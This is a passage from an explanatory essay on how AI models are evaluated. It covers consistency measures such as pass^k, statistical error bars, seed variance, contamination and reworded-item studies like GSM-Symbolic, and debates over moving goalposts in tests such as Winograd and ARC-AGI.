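Whether a model passes can depend on *k*. A model that is right 99% of the time on every item has a pass^10 of 90% but a pass^100 of 37%. Any person or imperfect model will fail if *k* is large enough, so *k* should reflect how many times in a row someone will depend on the answer.

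A user can take a majority vote without an answer key, but voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose an item has one tempting wrong answer. A vote of five answers is right 68% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time. GPT-3's most frequent answer to the question about four plates was apparently 4, so more votes would have made that wrong answer more likely to win.

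The best settings also depend on the measure. *Temperature* controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when one success is enough. An evaluator who calculates both from the same attempts will probably understate at least one of them.

### Humanity's First Exam

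In November 2026, Google researchers released a test built around consistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that most benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide its failures on simple tasks. Their exam has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, and more than half include a picture. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

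The questions in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers.

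The researchers tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% on a looser measure that required only one correct answer per family. When every answer in a family had to be right, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Faisal reports 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

Part of this fall is arithmetic. If a model had a 97% chance on every question and its errors were independent, it would complete only 61% of the families. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families. Concentrated errors are easier for a user to handle than evenly spread ones, provided that the user knows where to expect them. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on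 text. A low score on this exam is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons badly.

The 85.8% also doesn't estimate how reliably models answer easy questions in general, because the researchers chose the questions partly for being hard for models. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

This filter can let in questions that models usually answer correctly. If each of the five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of their 20 attempts was wrong, and the question could get in. The researchers chose the questions in May and June 2026 with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may not make the same mistakes. Still, the top models' true consistency on everyday questions is almost certainly higher than 85.8%.

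People also make mistakes on these questions. According to Faisal, at least three out of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The comparable figure for the models is higher, at 96% to 98%. Testing whether people are more consistent than the models would require giving people whole families of questions several times, but they would remember their earlier answers.

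### Luck in the choice of items

Even a model that always gave the same answers could get a lucky score, because the test might happen to contain items that suit it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the number of items and the standard error with every score. For a model that gets 80% on 30 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 66% to 94%. The model's accuracy on all such items could plausibly be 70% or 90%.

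Similar items provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a test asks five questions about each of 20 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss all five, the test is more like one with 20 items than one with 100. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that allowing for such groups can more than triple the standard error. Humanity's First Exam also contains families of related items. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes how the researchers accounted for them with a *bootstrap*. They resampled the exam 10,000 times, drawing whole families at random with repeats allowed, and measured how much the score varied.

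The usual formula for the interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. It works badly on short tests, especially when the score is near 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. One of its examples is a 20-item test in which models spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. The formula would give a model that got all 20 right a standard error of zero, as if it were certain that the model would always succeed. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, gives a range of 84% to 100% for the same result.

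### How much small maths tests move

A *seed* is a number that starts a program's random choices, so running a test with a new seed usually produces new answers. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models on three maths tests with 20 seeds each. Changing only the seed moved scores by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 on a test with 40. The larger figures in the paper's reported spread of 5 to 15 points are probably gaps between the best and worst runs, although the paper calls them standard deviations. With 30 independent items, chance alone can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, and the paper's results table gives none higher than that for the AIME.

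Gaps of this size were enough to make models look improved. The developers of OpenRS, a group of three models, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several maths tests over the model they started from. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged AIME scores over ten seeds, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and the original model scored 28.7%. Other teams had developed models from the same original with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Of these, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests, scoring 37.0% on the AIME.

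Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. They also found that running the same model on different computer clusters could change its AIME score by up to 8 points. The models they tested had only 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and failed most of the AIME problems. The score of a model that gets nearly everything right can't vary as much, so rerunning a strong model matters most when the test is hard for it.

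Close agreement between runs can also mislead. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, ran one model three times at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable next token. The standard deviation of its scores across runs was below half a point on every task measured. The paper rightly warns that this small spread can't show whether two models differ, because every run used the same items and the choice of items is the main source of uncertainty.

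A test that generates its own items can avoid this. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests conclusions that hold by default but can have exceptions, evaluated eight models on 20 draws of its data. About 95% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between models and test conditions, and little came from which items were drawn, though the check used only the easy difficulty level. This result can't show that the generated puzzles represent reasoning elsewhere.

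Repeating a test is not always practical. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run rather than an average. Its testing policy gives no separate reason for this rule, but puts it directly after the spending limit of $10,000 per run. The policy lists cost, staff time and the need to limit exposure of the private puzzles as reasons ARC Prize can't test every model, and these also apply to repeat runs. Four runs like the one in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would have cost about $75,000, and each would have sent the private games to OpenAI's servers again. Relying on single runs probably didn't affect the main conclusion about Astra, because all six runs with OpenAI's memory features scored above 96%. But with one run per score, the gap between 98.4% and 99.9% is weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

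### 91, 88, 92 and 89

For 91 right answers out of 100, the Wilson interval is about 84% to 95%, which extends well below the pass mark of 90%. The adults attempted the same 100 problems, so if the set happened to be easy, it was probably easy for them too. This makes the comparison between the model and the adults somewhat more reliable than the interval suggests.

The evaluator runs the test three more times with the same prompt and settings, and the four scores are 91, 88, 92 and 89. The earlier changes of wording had moved the score between 89 and 92, so they may have had no effect beyond ordinary luck. The results for individual problems are:

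| Times right in four runs | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| 4 | 80 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 |

The model's pass@1 is the average of the four scores, exactly 90%. Its pass@4 is 97% and its pass^4 is 80%. A majority vote would get at least 88 problems right, and as many as 95 if the two wrong answers differed on each of the seven problems that the model solved twice.

The fair figure to compare with the adults' results is 90, because each adult tried each problem once. Someone who wanted to impress could instead say that the model can solve 97 of the problems, and a critic could reply that it can be trusted with only 80. The adults might also have got different problems wrong on another day, but the evaluator has no measure of their consistency.

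Averaging four runs of the test reduces the standard error only from about 3.0 points to about 2.3. Even unlimited reruns would leave it at about 2.1, because the problems would still be the same 100. Reducing it to 1 point with a single run would require about 900 problems.

The official result is still 91, because the evaluator decided in advance to count one attempt at each problem. The evaluator adds the four-run average and the interval of 84% to 95% to the report, and removes a draft sentence that called the model "reliably" as good as the tested adults.

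## Reworded questions and remembered answers

Running the same 100 problems four times shows how consistent the model's answers are, but not whether it works them out or remembers them, because a model that had memorized every answer would also be consistent. The evaluator in the invented example took the problems from published workbooks, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

### How a model comes to know a test

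*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. In *Line Goes Up?*, a sceptical review of benchmarks, Fodor (2025) notes that popular tests often end up in training data soon after publication. A model can also score higher without memorizing any answers, by learning the form of a test's questions. Similarly, coaching for IQ tests raises people's scores on the part they practised, but those scores then predict performance on other tasks less well.

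*ARC-AGI-3* describes how training on near copies can help a model pass even a secret test. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same type and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of such puzzles, hardly any puzzle of that type is new to the model. A pass then shows that the model can solve this type of puzzle, but not that it can cope with unfamiliar problems.

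Keeping the test private protects against memorized answers, but not against near copies. Test makers can also use questions written after the model's training ended. Fodor cites a finding that GPT-3 models scored about 20 percentage points higher on older benchmarks than on newer ones. Another option is to have a program generate new questions. On SciEval, a science benchmark, GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right but only 26% of newly generated ones.

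Fodor treats the gap between public and private scores as a sign of how extensive contamination is, but the gap measures contamination only if the two sets are equally hard. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public ARC-AGI-3 games than on the private ones, but the public games may have been easier. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, and the first thing to rule out is a difference in difficulty.

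### Gemini 3 and the colour code

A model's output sometimes suggests that it has seen a test before. Language models receive the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as numbers, each standing for one of ten colours. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the colour code, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both colours were correct. Someone who picked two different colours for those numbers at random would get both right one time in 90.

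ARC Prize (2025) concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. The conclusion is convincing, but it doesn't show that the model had seen any private puzzles, because the material could have come from the public ones, which had been online since 2019. ARC Prize believes this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, though it can't tell how much, or whether any developer intended it.

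As a remedy, *ARC-AGI-3* recommends making private items differ in kind from the public ones. The makers checked the games for similarity and considered two games too alike if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

### Ways to change a question

An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can change the items and see whether the score falls. A *variant* is a changed version of an item that tests the same reasoning. The baker problem, with its 14 trays of 12 rolls and 95 sold, allows several:

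- **Changed names:** a candle maker fills 14 boxes with 12 candles each and sells 95.
- **Changed numbers:** the baker makes 17 trays of 13 rolls and sells 88.
- **An irrelevant sentence:** three of the trays are new.

In a fourth kind, the test maker slightly alters a famous puzzle so that the answer becomes obvious. A model that has memorized the original solution may still give it.

### GSM-Symbolic

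The best-known variant study came from Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the GSM8K word problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 problems, and tested 25 models. For another set, they added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. These are some of the scores, in percent:

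| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did. The irrelevant sentence lowered scores by far the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

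Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead reproduced steps from their training data. Their main evidence was that accuracy dropped when they changed the numbers in a question and when they added an irrelevant sentence. These two results have not held up equally well and are best judged separately.

### Sampling error and larger numbers

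*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, tested whether each model's score changed by a statistically significant amount when the questions had new names and numbers. Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse, and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that nearly all the drops they tested were significant.

The two sides disagree because they treated the score on the original problems differently. On the 50 sets of variants, o1-preview averaged 92.7 with a standard deviation of 1.82 points, so the standard error of that average is 1.82/√50, or 0.26. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score of 96 as exact, which makes the gap between 92.7 and 96 about 13 standard errors. But the 96 comes from only 100 answers and has its own standard error of about 2 points. Including that error reduces the gap to about 1.7 standard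 errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

Neither calculation matched each variant to its original. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Eight models showed a statistically significant change. If the new names and numbers made no difference, only about one model in 20 would cross the usual threshold by chance, so some of the effect is probably real. The other twelve models may also have been affected, but 100 original problems are too few to detect a drop of a few points.

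But the variants were also harder. Długosz and colleagues found that they had larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range. In one template that ICLR Blogposts examined, the original problem had 62 toys, while the variants always had between 100 and 500. ICLR Blogposts estimated that harder arithmetic alone would lower the score of Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, by 4.5 points on that template. The model's measured drop across all templates was 5.9 points.

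When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, the change stopped being significant in four of the eight models. For two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training. This is evidence that a few models relied on memory, but not that models in general did. All 20 models had under 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none was recent.

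### The irrelevant sentence, checked again

ICLR Blogposts found that the other result, the drop in scores when an irrelevant sentence was added, was statistically significant for every model, so it is unlikely to be luck. But the added sentences may not really have been irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this part with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its problems with irrelevant sentences, so Opus wrote new sentences for 945 problems. The models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the new sentences irrelevant. One of these said that four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. One of the others, in a problem about a basketball player's points, said that officials had later changed three of his baskets from three points to two, which anyone might reasonably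 take into account.

On the 117 problems with truly irrelevant sentences, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the original findings no longer describe the best models. But the drop also disappeared for the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so better models can't be the explanation. The ambiguous sentences seem to have caused most of GPT-4o's original drop.

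The sorting has a weakness, though. If a sentence misleads language models, a language model is also likely to label it ambiguous, so GPT-5.5 may have removed the items that the other models would have failed. Opus also sorted the sentences and kept 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The drops were still indistinguishable from zero, but Opus is a language model too. Human readers would be better judges. They would probably keep the kiwi problem, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi, and count the answer 185 as a mistake.

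### Famous puzzles made trivial

In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and the proof takes some ingenuity. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

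In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 famous puzzles trivial in this way. Every model they tested on the full set did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, and OpenAI's o3, the best on the easy versions, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

They also retold 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. If a model fails the trivial puzzle but solves the retold one, its trouble is probably with the familiar wording and not with the logic. These are the scores on the 64 puzzles, in percent:

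| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models that took this part did better on the retold puzzles. Human markers found that on 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer that repeated the famous solution almost exactly. Even its correct answer to the easy chameleon puzzle adapted the famous proof instead of simply pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons.

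This is the best evidence here that memory affects how models answer. Memory lowered their scores on the trivial puzzles, so some of those failures were false fails as far as the logic was concerned. It also makes the passes on the famous puzzles harder to trust. But familiar wording explains only part of the drop, because retelling the puzzles recovered only 9 of the 27 points that o1 had lost. The problem was already shrinking in 2025, when o3 did slightly better on these trivial puzzles than on the famous ones.

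### The same queue, described from behind

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* compares models' answers to paired problems as well as their total scores. Each problem describes a queue one pair of neighbours at a time ("Amy is in front of Bob") and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version describes the same queue in a different order and rewords some statements ("Bob is behind Amy"). The queues had between 4 and 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of problems at each length.

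For queues of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. Its average over the two versions was 73.1%, so if its answers to them had been unrelated, it would have got both right up to 53% of the time (0.731²). Getting one version right was therefore only weakly related to getting the other right.

GPT-5-mini's results show why it matters to compare answers within each pair. Over all lengths, it scored 70.0% on the original versions and 72.0% on the rewritten ones, but in about a third of the pairs it got exactly one version right. The two scores were close because it got only the original right nearly as often as it got only the rewritten version right.

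These models did little or no reasoning before answering. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort scored above 99% on both versions for queues of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the originals and 65.0% on the rewritten versions. Those longer problems also presented the statements differently, so length may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

The test doesn't require long chains of reasoning. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the queue, so one statement about either of them is enough to answer it. The failures show that rewording can change a model's answer, but they don't show that the model can't follow a long argument.

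### Testing people on the same variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild who really understood the maths would not vary so much when only the names change. Malek and colleagues call their trivial puzzles immediately obvious. Both claims are about people, so they need testing on people. ICLR Blogposts points out that people also make arithmetic slips and copy numbers wrongly. People fall for trick questions too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Someone who knows the chameleon puzzle might well say "no" to the easy version.

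Human scores can change how bad a model's failure looks. Fodor cites a study in which ChatGPT correctly judged about 35% of ungrammatical sentences, roughly 65 points short of a perfect score. People judged 75% correctly, so the model was still far behind them, but by about 40 points.

A fair variant test therefore needs a human control, in which people from the same population attempt the originals and the variants. Each person should see only one version of an item, because someone who has just solved the original will remember it. For a trivialized puzzle, some participants should already know the famous version, as the model probably does.

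The variants have to be as hard as the originals, with the same number of steps and numbers of similar size. If a template generates the variants, one simple check is whether it can also produce the original problem. Each variant should change one thing, so that the evaluator knows what caused a drop in the score, and several people should agree on its answer before any model is tested on it. The evaluator should write several variants of each problem so that one unlucky choice of numbers doesn't determine the result. The variants should stay private, because later models may otherwise be trained on them.

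A score that holds steady when the questions are reworded is only partial evidence against memorization. A model trained on enough near copies of the questions would handle new names and numbers easily.

### 84 against 91

In the invented example, the evaluator rewords each of the 100 problems, changing the names, objects and numbers but keeping the steps the same. The baker becomes a candle maker who fills 17 boxes with 13 candles each and sells 88. The model gets 84 right, compared with 91 on the originals.

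Suppose first that the two sets of problems have nothing to do with each other. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.91 × 0.09 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100), or about 4.7 percentage points.

The gap of 7 points is about 1.5 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. On this calculation, the evaluator can't rule out chance.

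But the problems come in pairs, and the evaluator can compare the two results for each pair:

| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 83 | 8 |
| **Original wrong** | 1 | 8 |

Only nine problems had different results in the two versions. If the two sets had been unrelated, about 22 would have (0.91 × 0.16 + 0.09 × 0.84 = 0.22), and the first calculation allowed for that much random variation. Pairing the results removes most of that variation, because a hard problem tends to be hard in both versions.

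If rewording made no difference, each of the nine changed answers would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The chance that at least eight of the nine would change in the same direction is 20/512, or 3.9%. This is McNemar's test, which *Competence-Based Evaluation* also uses. The result is clearer here because so few answers changed. If 14 answers had gone from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, the gap would still have been 7 points, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 19% of the time.

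On average, about ten answers changed between any two earlier runs of the original problems, so nine changes is normal. But it is unusual for eight of the nine to go from right to wrong. The gap is therefore probably more than luck, though a p-value of 3.9% is not overwhelming evidence.

The model's drop from 91 to 84 could still mean that the reworded problems are harder, since 17 × 13, for example, is less familiar than 14 × 12. The evaluator gives the reworded problems to forty new adults from the same population, and they average 86, compared with 90 for the first group on the originals. Rewording seems to have lowered the adults' average by 4 points and the model's score by 7. This 3-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 3.4, so there is little sign that the model relied on memory more than the adults did. The evaluator reports the model's 84 and the adults' 86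 alongside the official scores of 91 and 90.

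## When the standard changes after the result

The model in the invented example scored 91 against a pass mark of 90, so it passed. A critic could still object that the mark was too low, or that word problems were a poor test all along. The objection may be right, but it may also be a case of *moving the goalposts*, which means changing the standard for success after the attempt has begun or the result is known. The phrase usually describes someone who demands more after a success, but people who want a model to pass can also change the standard, by accepting less or picking a more convenient test.

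### The AI effect

The historian Pamela McCorduck observed in *Machines Who Think* that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating solving it as a sign of intelligence. The solution becomes part of some other field, which leaves AI researchers with the problems nobody has solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly remarked in 2002 that people call a system "just computation" once they understand how it works. Writers call this tendency the *AI effect*, and a popular summary of it, Tesler's theorem, defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet".

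Chess is the usual example. People had long thought that playing it well took intelligence, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said the machine had relied on brute force and understood nothing.

People who complain about moving goalposts point out how often the standard changes after a machine meets it. Scott Alexander argues in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that each time people have named something AI could never do without "real understanding", AI has gone on to do it. If a critic calls every test decisive until a machine passes it, no result could change the critic's mind. Probability theory also supports the complaint. Failing a test is evidence that a machine lacks an ability only if machines with the ability are more likely to pass than machines without it. A critic who would have counted a failure against the machine must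 therefore count a success in its favour, even if only slightly.

The critics answer that a pass can expose a weakness in the test. Before computers played chess, everyone who played it well could also hold a conversation and cook a meal. Deep Blue could do neither. Its victory showed that a machine could play chess at the highest level, but also that chess was a poor guide to other abilities. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who makes the general point that a machine that beats people on a test named after an ability has not necessarily beaten them at the ability. These critics accept the narrow claims among the four that one score may support, and dispute the broad ones.

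When a critic says, after a machine has passed a test, that the test didn't really show intelligence, the critic may be making an excuse or may have found a real flaw in the test. To show that the flaw is real, the critic has to explain what was wrong with the test without relying on the fact that a machine passed it.

### Choosing the test after seeing the scores

A company that wants its model to look successful rarely needs to change a pass mark, because it can choose which results to announce. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) point out in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that people now learn what a model can do mostly from press releases and company blog posts instead of peer-reviewed papers. They collected 139 model releases from 11 major developers in 2025 and found that the companies had highlighted 231 different benchmarks.

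Some of this variety is natural, since a model that makes pictures needs different tests from one that writes programs. But having so many tests to choose from also makes it easy to make a model look better than its rivals. If a new model is exactly as good as its rival and the company tries both on 20 tests, luck alone will put the new model ahead on about ten. If the company reports only those ten, the new model will appear to be better on every test.

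Companies also stop using tests that their models have passed. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, gathered the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. On 27, at least one company's models had reached 80%. Once a company's models did well on a benchmark, the company tended to use it less in later announcements or leave it out. This is often reasonable, because a test can hardly rank models that all score 95%. But critics do much the same when they replace a test that machines have passed, so companies are in a weak position to object.

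Deveci and Ataman also write that models had already passed 80% on nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025, but by their own figures the share was at most 73%, or 27 of 37. Of the 25 benchmarks on which no model had reached 80%, 10 were released before 2025 and 15 in 2025.

Sceptics can choose their tests too. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (The Big Questions, April 2023), the economist Steven Landsburg reported that GPT-4 had scored 4 out of 90 on questions from recent final exams in a second-year course. That same spring, another economist, Bryan Caplan, gave GPT-4 an A on one exam and the highest mark in the class on another. Quoting only one economist's results would be accurate but misleading.

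### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Each item is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, and it has a twin that differs by a word or two. In an example from Ananya, a tree falls in a storm and crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner says, "Now, I have to get it removed." Here "it" refers to the tree, but changing "removed" to "repaired" makes it refer to the roof.

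Levesque developed the idea with Leora Morgenstern and Ernest Davis, who later tested GPT-3 on odd questions. They claimed that anything that answered such questions correctly would very probably be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people, but they deliberately didn't claim that it would really be thinking. They wanted questions that people found easy but that a program couldn't answer from statistics about which words occur together. The software company Nuance sponsored a $25,000 prize for a program that matched people, with a threshold of 90%, but no program came close at the 2016 contest.

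Scores then rose quickly. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance on the original items scored 57.1% in 2018, and a version of the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1% the following year. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) notes that the systems that passed 90% had received extra training on problems of this kind.

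The sentences also turned out to contain shortcuts. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can pick the roof without working out what happened in the storm. Ananya describes a 2021 study in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the sentences until they made no sense. A person could only have guessed, getting about 50% right, but RoBERTa got at least 60%. If RoBERTa used word associations to answer some questions correctly and guessed the rest, the associations must have given it at least 20% of the answers, because 20% plus half of the remaining 80% makes 60%. Word associations can't explain RoBERTa's whole score, though, because it had sometimes scored above 80% on the proper sentences.

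Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, Morgenstern and Gary Marcus, accept that machines have beaten the challenge. They don't conclude that machines have acquired common sense, and they say only that the sentences "seem to require" it.

This change of mind was mostly fair. The designers had ruled out word statistics from the start, so they weren't inventing a new condition after losing. The flaw would also matter if people took the test, because a person who answered from word associations would show no more common sense than RoBERTa did. The paper also records the defeat in its title. But the designers had been wrongly confident that their sentences prevented such shortcuts, so their next opinion about what a machine can't do without common sense deserves somewhat less trust.

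Other researchers released a harder successor, WinoGrande, in 2019. It has more than 43,000 sentences, and an algorithm filters out those whose word associations reveal the answer. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* mentions another proposal, to make the model explain its answers. Having the model pick an explanation from a list makes the questions harder to write, while letting it write its own makes the answers harder to mark. None of the three companies that Deveci and Ataman studied adopted a new commonsense benchmark after 2023, so the argument seems to have faded without being settled.

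### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Test makers can avoid some of these accusations by announcing from the start that they will replace the test. ARC Prize describes its series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence. As AI closes part of the gap, the makers design a new test for what remains:

| Version | Released | Abilities it was meant to test | Early AI score | Later AI score |
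|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Learning a new rule from a few examples | about 5% | about 80% (late 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Interpreting symbols, combining rules, applying rules in context | 3% | 91.25% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring, modelling, setting goals, planning | 0.5% | 99.9% (September 2026) |

The blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, defends such a series with a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos called a research programme *progressive* if its changes lead to new predictions, and *degenerating* if they only protect it from contrary evidence. Astronomy has examples of both. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths. These changes were degenerating because they explained existing observations but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed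 from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers made a progressive change. They proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. According to gus1365199, ARC-AGI is progressive because each version specifies what a machine still lacks and provides a test that a machine could pass. By the same standard, a critic who only finds new reasons to say "that isn't intelligence" is defending a degenerating programme.

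The distinction is useful. ARC Prize also meets a stricter standard, because it admitted that one of its predictions had failed. Before launching the third version, its staff expected people to keep learning games in fewer actions than AI, even after AI could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra, with its developer's memory features, used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize reported this and wrote that Astra "clears this bar".

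The foundation also said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence. When Astra got one and the foundation declined to call it generally intelligent, it was keeping to its stated terms. (Its decision to report scores with developers' memory features came after a poor result for an earlier model, but it kept the Standard score as well, so it added a standard without removing one.)

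When a test is revised after models do well on it, a low first score on the new version tells us little. The makers look for tasks that current models fail, so each version starts with a wide gap between people and machines. How long the gap lasts is more informative. It lasted about five years for the first version, roughly one year for the second and six months for the third. Some of this acceleration is due to more people working on the later versions, but anyone who cites the next low score as proof of a deep limitation should mention these figures too.

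The next version may also lose its comparison with ordinary people. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Few ordinary people could do either in a 90-minute test session. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that any new reasoning test must give up at least one of four traditional features: using only text, being short, being easy to grade, and containing tasks that human experts do better than AI. A test that gives up the last feature can still rank models, but failing it wouldn't show that a model lacks an ability people have.

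### A bet on five pictures

People who expect to argue about a result can agree on the terms first and bet on it. Alexander's best-known AI bet was about image generators, not reasoning, but it led to arguments familiar from reasoning tests. In June 2022, he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by 1 June 2025 an image generator would be able to follow at least three of five detailed prompts. One prompt was for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven on a woman's shoulder holds a key. Another was for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The generator would make ten images for each prompt, and at least one had to be "correct in every particular" for the prompt to count. If Alexander and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

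This standard was fairly low. A generator that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image per prompt in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It would succeed on three or more of the five prompts, and win the bet, about 77% of the time.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on Astral Codex Ten. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. He counted three of Imagen's scenes as correct: a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a robot farmer with a red basketball. Only its little hat made the robot look like a farmer, but Alexander accepted it because the switch to robots had made the prompt harder. Another Google model, Parti, got two scenes right. It also drew a third correctly in its eleventh image, but Alexander did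 not count that one.

In a comment on Marcus's blog, Vitor refused to concede. Edwin Chen then asked the professional evaluators of AI output at his company, Surge, to judge the images, and they accepted only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and added it to a public list of mistakes, according to the wiki page *Edwin Chen*.

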